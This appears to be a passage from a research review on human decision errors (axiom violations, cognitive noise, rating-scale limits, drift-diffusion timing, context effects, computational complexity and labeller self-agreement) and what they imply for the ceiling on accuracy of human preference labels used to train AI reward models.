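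### Teaching people about biases

In *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015), people played a computer game or watched a video about several biases, including anchoring. The game also gave players practice and personal feedback. It reduced measured bias by more than 30 per cent immediately and by more than 20 per cent at least two months later, in each of two experiments. The video also helped, but generally less. Teaching had a lasting effect, but more than half of the bias remained.

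Training is more useful if it carries over to tasks unlike the lesson. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the training to 290 graduate students either before or after they solved a business case. The students did not know that the case tested confirmation bias, the habit of seeking evidence for what one already believes. Those trained first were 29 per cent less likely to choose the inferior solution that this habit favours. The timing depended on course schedules, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the training transferred better than regret training did between the delivery game and the space game.

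A short lesson does not always make people's choices more consistent. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave a randomly chosen half of their students some training in probability before a series of investment choices. The trained students made 5.6 inconsistent choices on average, compared with 6.0 for the others, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

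### Is breaking a rule of choice a mistake?

Many choices have no correct answer, so researchers check whether a person's choices are consistent. Two of the consistency rules, called axioms, matter directly for preference labels. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that someone who picks A from a set of three still picks A when one of the other two is removed. The Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single fixed reward, so labels that fit it satisfy both axioms, apart from noise.

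Other axioms concern risk. They matter when a reward function has to rank uncertain outcomes by their average reward, as with the gamble discussed in the previous section. The most disputed is independence, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which one a person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous problem that tests it. Imagine a draw from 100 tickets:

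| | 10 tickets | 1 ticket | 89 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Option B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| Option C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Option D | $5 million | nothing | nothing |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. This violates the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on the last 89 tickets, as do C and D. On the other 11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D, so the axiom requires anyone who picks A to pick C. The statistician Leonard Savage, who defended the axiom, violated it when he first saw the problem. He then changed his answer and wrote that he had corrected an error.

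Slovic and Tversky (1974) tested whether other people would reach the same conclusion. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind, presented arguments for following the axiom, and let them choose again, but the violations persisted. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, note that two much larger recent studies found the same result. The choices alone don't show whether someone who keeps such a pair of answers has a reason, such as a special dislike of missing out on a guaranteed million, or has failed to follow the argument.

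### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 students six axioms as simple diagrams. For each axiom, the students said whether they wanted the rule to choose between lotteries for them or preferred to choose for themselves, and either answer could determine their pay. About 85 per cent handed the choice to a given axiom, but only about 10 per cent did so for rules written as the axioms' opposites, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A".

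The students then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Endorsing an axiom evidently did not help students follow it. Those who had endorsed an axiom broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that was not significant. Finally, the researchers showed each student every conflict between their choices and the axioms they had endorsed. Students could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or do nothing.

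| Axiom | What it requires | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Choose the same way when the same question returns | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep preferring A to B when a third option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if you prefer A to B and B to C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
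| Branch independence | Ignore what two lotteries pay on the tickets where they match | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the lottery with the better chance of beating every amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposite rules | | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

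The rest of the revisions changed both the rule and the choices, or changed the choices but still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by the students' own standards, but are more cautious about the 37 per cent. Students may have grown tired, since they left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity for an axiom and 40 per cent at the last. That rise could be chance, but in another version of the experiment, with more conflicts to review, that share rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

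Students also changed a fifth of the choices that conflicted with the opposite rules, which hardly anyone finds sensible, so some people will change their choices to fit whatever rule is on the screen. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test of the independence axiom online with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts with the axiom and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. The revisions in that experiment are therefore no evidence that people thought the axiom was right.

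Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data to make this comparison, allowing for the fact that some students contributed many more violations than others. Students repaired violations of an axiom significantly more often than violations of its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The lack of a significant difference for consistency means little, because only 5 per cent of students had endorsed its opposite, which left seven violations for comparison.

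The researchers then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people. On average, participants repaired 21 per cent of their violations of the axiom and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference was significant, but both rates were lower than those of the original students, who had repaired 71 and 17 per cent by the same measure. Inattention may explain much of the drop, since at least 29 per cent of the online participants endorsed both the axiom and its opposite. In total, 78 per cent endorsed the axiom and 51 per cent endorsed its opposite.

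### Why the studies disagree

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, argue that the original design favoured the axioms. The axioms looked better beside their absurd opposites, and the lotteries were displayed in a way that did not show why anyone might want to break the axioms. The analysis of revisions also left out everyone who had declined an axiom at the start.

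They therefore showed 237 students in Bonn only genuine axioms, which they called "choice assistants", and let everyone reconsider every choice. Students could also use the display to compare what two lotteries would pay on the same draw. In one pair, both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying €30. The first has a 42 per cent chance of paying €9 and the second has a 38 per cent chance, so the first is better according to dominance. But on a fifth of the draws, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who expects to regret that outcome might deliberately choose the second.

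Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the student ended up endorsing the axiom and following it. They counted it as intentional if the student ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70 per cent of the clear cases were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. However, when they kept only students who had endorsed the axiom at the start, as in the earlier study, the intentional share fell by about 30 points for every axiom:

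| Axiom | Intentional share, all students | Intentional share, initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from whom the researchers count. Many violations are mistakes among people who want to follow the rule, but many people don't want to follow it. In Bonn, only 40 per cent initially endorsed branch independence and 54 per cent endorsed consistency. Consistency was also a more demanding rule there, because students had to treat two lotteries with the same odds alike, even when the lotteries paid out on different draws.

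The word "intentional" may be too strong, though. Students count as intentional violators if they declined an axiom at the start, broke it and then clicked through the revision screens without changing anything. Students left their view of the axiom unchanged in 90 per cent of all cases, and the classification does not distinguish those who had thought about it from those who, presumably, had not. More than half of the students also fell outside the clear categories, for instance because they endorsed an axiom and went on breaking it.

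Benjamin and colleagues dealt with complexity differently, by splitting independence into six simpler rules. They had 596 Cornell University students make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and showed them essentially the same choice in several formats. When a student's answers differed, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose the same way or differently. Of these students, 237 repeated the exercise two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the possible number, and their violations of transitivity from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent.

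The question may have hinted that consistency was the right answer, but students were not changing answers just because someone had asked. When asked the same question about pairs of answers that already agreed, they changed only 1.9 per cent of them, compared with 46.0 per cent of the conflicting pairs. Reconsideration also made their choices less noisy, reducing the estimated variance of the errors by 70 per cent under a standard model of attitudes to risk.

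One of the six rules gained no support among students, even after several rounds of reconsideration. Under this rule, an investor's choice at age 50 should not depend on whether the investor can see what might have happened earlier but did not. Students who chose differently when they saw those lost possibilities kept doing so. This helps reconcile the results with those of Slovic and Tversky, because anyone who rejects one component of the independence axiom rejects the whole axiom, even if the other five components seem sensible.

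### Three kinds of failure

These experiments contain at least three kinds of failure, and they have different implications for a reward model.

People correct some violations once they see them. The best examples are laboratory violations of transitivity and of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and most of the inconsistent investment choices. These people could choose consistently but had not noticed the conflict. Endorsing a rule did not make people break it less often, so a developer could not rely on instructions alone. An interface could show labellers their own circular choices and ask whether they want to change any.

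People stand by other violations. Many people keep their answers to the Allais problem, and the investors kept responding to lost possibilities. If they understand what they are doing, the preference model is at fault because it leaves out something they care about. Training them to obey the axiom would make their answers conform more often, but it would also remove information about what they care about from the labels.

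Finally, some errors persist although people want to avoid them, and only these are direct evidence of limited capacity. The students in Nairobi are the clearest case, because they wanted the $130, spent longer on the questions and still got most of them wrong. The conflicts that students left unresolved in the laboratory may be another case, if the students could not see how a rule applied to their choices, but fatigue would produce the same result.

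Even the Nairobi results do not establish a fixed ceiling on accuracy, since counts and a familiar story raised it without any change in the people. In Bonn, 52 per cent of students violated dominance at least once when the display matched the lotteries draw by draw, but nobody did in a separate group of 112 who saw the same lotteries with the amounts listed in order. None of these experiments combined very high pay with thorough training and a clear display, so it is not known which errors would survive all three.

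### How similar is judging AI outputs?

Labellers usually compare two finished answers, whereas the students in Nairobi had to produce their own. Comparing can be easier, because someone who would have answered 10 to the bat-and-ball question might change their mind on seeing 5 with the sum written out. But a fluent explanation of the wrong answer could make the error harder to notice. The researchers also chose problems because people often get them wrong, so an error rate of 80 or 90 per cent on the hardest ones is a poor guide to how often labellers fail on ordinary prompts.

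The effect of effort probably carries over to labelling better than the error rates do. Paying labellers more should help when a careful second look would expose the error, as with an answer that sounds right but contradicts itself. It should help much less when the labeller doesn't know how to check the answer, as when a medical response misuses a base rate. That labeller may feel sure of the label, so a developer can't rely on confidence ratings to find such errors.

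The lottery experiments are less similar to labelling. A person choosing between two summaries is not weighing probabilities, so the axioms about risk hardly apply. Transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives do apply, and developers can test them by having the same person compare three responses in pairs and then choose among all three. But a labeller might prefer one response for its accuracy, another for its clarity and a third for its tone, and end up with circular preferences that they are willing to defend. Labellers may therefore not correct their circular choices at the high rate that investors did.

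## What in human cognition keeps the remaining gap open?

The students in Nairobi worked longer when a correct answer was worth $130 and still got most of the questions wrong, so something other than effort was limiting them. Research on perception and choice suggests four possible explanations: people combine evidence imprecisely, they stop gathering it early, they value an option relative to whatever is beside it, and some problems need more computation than anyone can do. The experiments use patterns, tones, bets and puzzles, so they are better evidence of how each process works than of how many labelling errors it causes.

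### Noise in combining evidence

A labeller comparing two long answers has to combine many small observations, such as a doubtful claim or a clear explanation, into one verdict. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) studied this step with a card game for which they knew the correct calculation. Participants watched 2 to 16 "cards", striped patterns tilted at various angles, at about three per second, and then said which of two decks the cards came from. One deck's cards tended to lean left and the other's right, but both decks contained every angle, so a single card was only weak evidence. Another version had three decks.

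The best strategy is to give each card a score for how strongly it favours one deck, add up the scores, and choose the deck the total favours. People did better with more cards, but always did worse than this strategy would. They might have misperceived the tilts, lost precision while scoring and adding, or reached the right total and then pressed the wrong button.

The number of cards helps to separate these explanations. A slip in responding happens once per trial, however many cards there are, whereas errors in seeing or adding happen with every card and build up. The unexplained variability in people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so slips could not be the main cause. Poor eyesight could explain the results only if people needed a difference of about 19 degrees to tell two angles apart. In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes asked about the last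 card alone, and people needed only 2.4 degrees.

When Drugowitsch and colleagues fitted all three sources of error together, errors in scoring and adding accounted for 89 per cent of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second. They estimated that these errors alone would make people depart from the best choice on 13 to 16 per cent of trials, compared with 2 or 3 per cent for each of the other two sources.

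In a third experiment, participants saw the same sequences again without knowing it. A consistent bias would lead someone to repeat a mistake, whereas noisy mental arithmetic may lead to a different answer. Participants showed biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, but these explained only about a third of the excess variability. The other two-thirds was random, and people lost roughly 30 per cent of the information in each card to it. *Premature commitment to uncertain decisions during human NMDA receptor hypofunction*, a later drug study that used the same kind of model, also located the errors at this stage, with or without the drug.

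Accuracy did not improve during the experiments, although participants were told the right answer after every trial. Drugowitsch and colleagues conclude that the brain was working near its maximum precision, and that this sets an upper bound on how accurate people can be. Two sessions of about an hour are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the researchers leave open whether days or weeks of practice would help. They also didn't vary the speed of the cards, but *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a review of such research, describes a follow-up on visual search that found a similar amount of computational noise when people could look for as long as they liked.

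Choices between gambles are closer to preference labels, because people report what they want and can see all the relevant numbers. Sanborn and colleagues report that when two gambles have similar average payouts, people reverse about a quarter of their choices on seeing the same pair again. Some of these reversals come from a gradual shift towards safer options, but more than 14 per cent of repeated choices were still inconsistent after researchers allowed for that shift.

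People choose much more consistently when one gamble is plainly better. Suppose one gamble offers a 15 per cent chance of £30 and a 10 per cent chance of £10, and the other offers a 10 per cent chance of £30 and a 15 per cent chance of £10. Their average payouts differ by only £1, but choosing between them requires no trade-off. In two studies of such pairs, people were inconsistent only 2 to 5 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a small difference that is easy to see.

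### Why fine rating scales add little

A developer could ask labellers to score each answer by itself instead of asking which answer is better. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments on a basic version of this task, in which people heard or saw one thing at a time and had to say which of several known possibilities it was. Listeners never confused two or three tones of different pitch and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

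Miller measured performance in bits. One bit separates two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles that number. When listeners identified tones by pitch, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to naming about six tones without error, however many tones the experimenter used. The average across all the attributes he reviewed was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. People could distinguish about four levels of saltiness and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. If judgements of an answer's quality resemble these, a 100-point scale will record little more information than a 7-point one.

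Extra time made little difference. People could take as long as they wanted to respond, and showing them lines for five seconds instead of a brief flash raised capacity only from 2.6 to 3.0 bits. For decades, practice also seemed to help little. In one experiment with tones, 12,000 trials and cash incentives improved performance by only 8.5 per cent.

But *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (Dodds, Donkin and colleagues, 2009) found much larger gains with lines. Participants practised naming 30 line lengths over ten sessions. Their accuracy improved by 22 per cent in one version of the task and 19 per cent in another, and was still rising at the end. They gained about 0.8 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 1.7 times as many categories. They still improved, though more slowly, when the researchers darkened the room and hid the edges of the screen so that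 nobody could use them as a ruler. Dodds and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments found so little learning, and the limit looked fixed for fifty years, partly because those experiments used tones and small sets.

Miller also described ways round the limit. One is to make relative judgements, as labellers do when they compare two responses. Another is to judge several attributes separately. In one experiment, listeners rated six properties of each sound, and their ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to distinguish about 150 categories, although they judged each property less precisely than if they had rated only that property. By analogy, separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone should contain more information than one overall score.

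Comparisons become even noisier if labellers must also rate how strong their preference is. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, people also had to judge whether the evidence was strong enough either to report high confidence or to overrule a hint that the other square was more likely to be correct. Both judgements reduced people's effective sensitivity by a similar amount. A label such as "much better" or "slightly better" therefore carries more detail than a plain choice, but the added detail is less reliable.

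### How much more time helps

Psychologists often describe the effect of time with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person keeps a running total of the evidence for one option over the other, starting from zero. At each moment the total moves towards the better option on average, but with random noise. The person chooses when the total reaches a threshold, a, on either side. The average rate of movement is the drift, v, which is larger when the options differ more or the person is better at judging them. A higher threshold means the person is more cautious.

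If the noise has a standard size of 1, the results are:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

The accuracy formula follows from treating the running total as evidence about whether the drift is +v or −v. A total of x makes the log-odds in favour of +v equal to 2vx. The person always stops when the total reaches +a or −a, so the log-odds of being right are always 2av.

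With a drift of 0.5, raising the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold (a) | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.05 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.43 |
| 4 | 98% | 7.71 |

Doubling the threshold from 1 to 2 more than triples the time and raises accuracy by 15 points. Doubling it again adds only 10 more points.

The accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. If the drift equals a constant k times the difference in reward, the rationality coefficient β equals 2ak, where a reflects the labeller's caution and k their skill. β therefore falls when the labeller hurries. The model also predicts how long each choice takes, so a learning algorithm can use response times as extra data.

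So far there is no ceiling, since a patient enough person can reach any accuracy below 100 per cent. But this assumes that the evidence always leads towards the better option in the end. A labeller who has misread the prompt will collect more and more evidence for the wrong answer. Researchers represent this by letting the drift vary between occasions, with average v and standard deviation s. On some occasions it points the wrong way, and extra time then only makes the error more certain. With unlimited time, accuracy equals the share of occasions on which the drift points the right way:

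maximum accuracy = Φ(v / s)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The maximum is 69 per cent if v is half of s, 84 per cent if v equals s, and 98 per cent if v is twice s.

This cap limits a labeller's accuracy on one occasion, but not necessarily across several. If the labeller returns a week later and reads the prompt afresh, the drift may be different. If each of three independent judgements has an 84 per cent chance of being right, the majority verdict is right 93 per cent of the time. Three short sessions can therefore give a more accurate verdict than one very long one, unless the labeller misreads the prompt the same way every time.

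*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of practice by giving 90 people the same seven tasks every week for twelve weeks. In one task, people watched 200 moving dots and said whether the ones moving together were going left or right. With practice, their drift rate rose, meaning they extracted evidence faster, and their threshold fell, meaning they needed less evidence before answering. They used part of the gain to answer sooner instead of more accurately. Accuracy still improved at every level of difficulty, but by smaller and smaller amounts. The study fitted one drift rate per session, so it doesn't show whether practice reduces the variation that causes the cap.

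Practice also made choices about money less random. The equivalent of β rose for choices between lottery tickets and for choices between a small payment now and a larger one later. However, over the same weeks people became more patient and more willing to gamble. If labellers change in the same way, a developer who gives them months of practice will get more consistent labels, but the preferences behind those labels will have shifted.

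### Value relative to what is beside it

A £1 difference in price stands out between two sandwiches but seems negligible between two houses. One explanation is that nerve cells can only fire so fast, so they must represent a vast range of values with a limited range of firing rates. According to the theory of efficient coding, the brain devotes that limited range to the differences that matter in the current situation. In *Optimal utility and probability functions for agents with finite computational precision*, Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues (2020) ask which internal scales would work best for a decision-maker with this limit.

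Divisive normalisation is one proposed way for the brain to do this. It divides the value of each option by a constant plus the total value of everything on offer:

coded value of A = A / (constant + sum of all values)

Suppose A is worth 50, B is worth 40 and the constant is 10. With only these two on offer, the coded values are 0.50 and 0.40, a difference of 0.10. Adding an option worth 30 raises the divisor from 100 to 130, which shrinks the difference to 0.077. If people picked A over B 73 per cent of the time when the difference was 0.10, and the noise stays the same, they will now do so 68 per cent of the time. Adding an option that few people want has made their choice between A and B less reliable.

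Other context effects can change which option is ahead. Suppose a labeller cares equally about accuracy and clarity, and sees these answers:

| | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 4 |
| Answer B | 4 | 8 |
| Answer C | 7 | 3 |

A and B are equally good. C is worse than A in both accuracy and clarity, so nobody has a reason to choose it. But in experiments with consumer products, adding an option like C tends to make people choose A more often, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Relative coding could produce this effect if people judge each quality against its range among the options they see. Without C, both qualities run from 4 to 8, so A's lead in accuracy and B's lead in clarity each fill the whole range. Adding C stretches the range for clarity to 3 to 8, so B's lead fills four-fifths of it, while A's lead still fills the whole range for accuracy.

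The compromise effect is a similar tendency to favour the middle option. A medium-length answer may gain on a short one when a very long one appears beside them. No fixed scale of value can produce either effect, because people would choose two options with the same value and the same noise equally often, whatever else was available. On a fixed scale, a new option can only take choices away from the others, but the attraction effect can give A a larger share of all choices than it had before C appeared. It is less certain that coding is the cause. People may instead pick A because it is clearly better than C, which makes the choice easy to justify.

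Most preference labels compare only two responses, so no third option can distort them directly, but the pair is still a context that can affect judgement. With only two answers, any difference on a quality spans the whole range the labeller sees for it. A labeller who judges by range therefore treats all differences as equally large, and in effect counts the qualities on which each answer wins. Suppose three answers score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2) for accuracy, clarity and tone. The first beats the second on two of the three qualities, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Glimcher (2022) notes that no stable utility function can describe circular choices like these.

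Collecting more labels with the same display doesn't remove context effects, because they shift judgements in a consistent direction and so don't average out. Longer deliberation may not remove them either. In some experiments, the attraction and compromise effects were weaker under time pressure, which suggests that they develop as people compare the options. Developers can at least vary which responses appear together, so that no response always benefits from being shown with the same alternative. But if people form a preference only when asked, there may be no context-independent value for the labels to measure.

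Even checking whether a set of choices could have come from fixed scales is difficult. Random utility models are a broad family, including Bradley-Terry, in which each choice follows a ranking drawn at random from a fixed distribution. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that deciding whether choice data fit any such model is NP-hard, even when the data consist only of pairwise choices. This means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Many ordinary decisions are hard in the same way.

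### Problems with too many combinations

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to find the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 sets. Checking one set per second would take over an hour, and with 40 items it would take about 35,000 years. Shortcuts help, but no known shortcut prevents exponential growth in the work in every case.

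Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave people problems of this kind with 10 or 12 items. The computer added up the weights and values, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, a review of this research, reports that participants had five minutes per problem and almost never used all of it. Only a minority found the best set. They often found it quickly, but appeared not to realise that they had. Performance fell as problems became harder by computer scientists' measures, and Murawski and Bossaerts also found signs that limited memory reduced performance.

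More effort does not always help. *Not so smart?*, a study that used eight such problems, found that so-called smart drugs increased people's effort but lowered its quality.

People can easily check that a packed knapsack stays under the weight limit, but to know that it is the best one possible they would have to rule out all the others. Labellers can therefore compare the value of two packed knapsacks with two sums, while regret-based labels require them to search for the best possible knapsack and say how far each one falls short of it.

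In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, Camara (2021) asks what such limits imply for consistent decision-making. For example, someone who dislikes risk might be offered two bets on the same coin toss, one paying £100 on heads and the other £100 on tails. Each bet is risky on its own, so the person might prefer a certain £45 to either. If they decide on each bet separately, they take £45 twice and end up with £90, but the two bets together would have paid a certain £100. To avoid such mistakes, they must consider the decisions jointly, and each additional decision doubles the number of combinations.

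Camara represents the chooser as a general-purpose computer and calls choices tractable if the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. This allows far more computation than any unaided person could do. He calls choices rational if they maximise the average of some continuous utility function. His first theorem covers people who treat their decisions as interchangeable, as an investor might treat income from different assets. If their choices are both rational and tractable, they must behave as if they made each decision separately, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. Their utility is then a sum with one term per decision, so an investor who cares about total income must ignore risk altogether.

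When decisions are not interchangeable, the problem can stay tractable even if some of them are linked. In Camara's example, a consumer chooses where to live, whether to buy sunscreen and whether to buy a winter coat. Both purchases depend on the location but not on each other, so the consumer can plan the purchases for each possible location and then pick a location. The problem becomes intractable again if there are too many such links.

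He then shows that, for many goals, no method can run in a reasonable time, obey the axioms of expected utility and guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best possible result. Fast methods that violate the axioms can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as half. A person with such a goal may therefore do better by making choices that look inconsistent. If a labeller judges a complicated plan with many uncertain parts, perfectly consistent labels could mean that the labeller is ignoring how the parts affect one another.

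These theorems rest on unproved conjectures, including P ≠ NP, the widely held belief that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. They also concern the hardest cases as problems grow, so they do not imply that a choice with three or four parts is too hard for anyone. Yet people often treat even small decisions separately, which is called narrow bracketing. In experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping, *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) found that narrow bracketing best described 74 per cent of subjects, while considering the decisions together best described 13 per cent. Many of the narrow bracketers presumably could have combined the decisions but didn't think to, and a better display or a reminder might help them.

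Reminders and practice are not enough for large problems, and a faster judge is only a limited help. A judge who searches every combination and becomes a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. The limit therefore applies to teams of experts, people with computers and AI judges as well as to a single annotator, although they reach it at very different problem sizes.

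### Are these errors a good use of limited resources?

If thinking takes time and effort, even the best available strategy will sometimes produce errors. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a way to study the mind from this starting point. Researchers specify a task and the resources a person has for it, work out which strategy uses those resources best, and compare its results with what people do. If the results differ, they revise their assumptions about the task or the resources and repeat the process. The economic theory of rational inattention applies a similar idea to the cost of information.

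The drift-diffusion example shows how accepting more errors can be worthwhile. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 improved accuracy by 15 percentage points but took 2.1 more units of time. The higher threshold is better only if a unit of time is worth less than about 7 per cent as much as a correct answer. If time is worth more than that, a threshold of 1 is the better of the two, even though the person will be wrong 27 per cent of the time.

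The same reasoning can explain particular biases. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes a model in which maintaining precise beliefs takes mental resources. The best strategy is then to let old evidence fade, which would lead people to give too much weight to recent events, as participants did in the card game. Sanborn and colleagues suggest that noise may also be useful. If the brain reasons by sampling a few possibilities at a time, randomness helps it reach possibilities it would otherwise miss.

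Critics object that this approach can explain almost any behaviour, because researchers choose the costs. *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* shows that different choices can predict opposite errors. If precise beliefs are costly, people should estimate probabilities as less extreme than they are, and so overestimate the probability of rare events. If believing that the world is unpredictable is costly, they should underestimate it. Experiments have found both errors, in different kinds of task.

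The Nairobi results present a similar difficulty. On most of the questions, a bonus a hundred times larger did not produce many more correct answers, although a simple cost-benefit account suggests it should. Finding the right approach to an unfamiliar problem may take more effort than even $130 would justify, but this explains the results only if someone can measure that effort independently. A stricter test would estimate a person's noise and required effort in one task, fix those numbers, and use them to predict the same person's errors in another.

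Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource-rationality convincing as a method but rejects it as a standard for how people ought to reason. For preference labels, it also matters whose resources the strategy saves. An annotator who is paid per item and stops at 73 per cent accuracy may be using their own time very well, but the developer still has to train on the 27 per cent of labels that are wrong.

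## How consistent are preference labels in practice, and what ceiling does that imply?

People who saw the same pair of similar gambles twice reversed about a quarter of their choices. A developer can test whether labellers are as inconsistent about AI outputs by showing them the same two responses again some days later and measuring their self-agreement, the share of pairs that they label the same way both times. Few teams publish this figure, and most papers instead report how often different people agree with one another. Outsiders can rarely calculate self-agreement themselves because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model as of 2026 comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

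### Disagreement between people

Suppose half the labellers always prefer the shorter of two answers and the other half always prefer the longer. Two labellers picked at random will agree only half the time, although each is consistent. If all the labellers choose by tossing a coin instead, two of them will also agree half the time. We therefore can't tell from the rate of agreement between people whether they have different tastes or no settled view.

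Researchers can separate these explanations by having the same people label the same pairs twice. Let p be the probability that a particular person picks response A from a particular pair. If the labels are independent, then on average over the pairs:

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × (variance of p across people)

Here p is the probability that a person chooses the first of two responses. If half the people always choose the first and the rest always choose the second, the variance of p is 0.25 and self-agreement is 50 percentage points higher than agreement between people. If everyone chooses at random, p is 0.5 for all of them and the two rates are equal. If self-agreement were 80 per cent and agreement between people 70 per cent, the variance would be half the gap, or 0.05, so people's probabilities would typically lie about 22 percentage points from the average.

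In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two experts agreed on an average of 71.4 per cent of pairs. Random choices would agree 50 per cent of the time, so researchers often rescale agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On that scale, the experts scored 0.43 overall, 0.50 for reports on law and regulation, and 0.35 for reports on the arts.

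Other tasks give very different figures. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and their agreement was 0.47 after the researchers dropped a sixth who agreed less with the others. In 63 per cent of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. Where both picked a side, agreement averaged 0.68. Agreement was only 0.24 among people who compared research proposals for *What Proves You Wrong* (2026). By contrast, nine people's ratings of AI responses in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967. High correlations are easier to reach when some responses are plainly much better than others.

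Agreement was already low in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, with researchers and annotators agreeing about 63 per cent of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that 50 online participants matched the dataset's labels on only 56 per cent of pairs.

Some disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But personal traits, including their combinations, explained only 7 per cent of the variation in ratings, so a developer could not predict most disagreements from a labeller's background. Other disagreement looks more like indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how annotators read each pair of responses,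 reports more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice.

### Asking the same person twice

The most direct recent measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers but had notes about the participant for only one of them. Participants could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

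| First judgement | Preferred the same answer again | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers had used a language model to select pairs of answers that differed substantially. Even so, when people who had called one answer much better judged the pair again, they failed to prefer that answer about a quarter of the time. A second judgement of "about the same" also counted as a failure, so not all of these were full reversals.

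Ten people are too few to give a precise rate. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the data are compatible with a true self-agreement rate of about 57 to 77 per cent. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction but could be due to chance (p is about 0.17).

### From self-agreement to a ceiling

Suppose that a person's repeated labels for a pair are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin. Let q be the probability of the label they give more often, which lies between 0.5 (a pure guess) and 1 (a certain answer). The best way to predict their next label is to name the more frequent one, and this prediction is right with probability q. The person agrees with themselves if they give the frequent label twice or the rare label twice:

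self-agreement on one pair = q² + (1 − q)²

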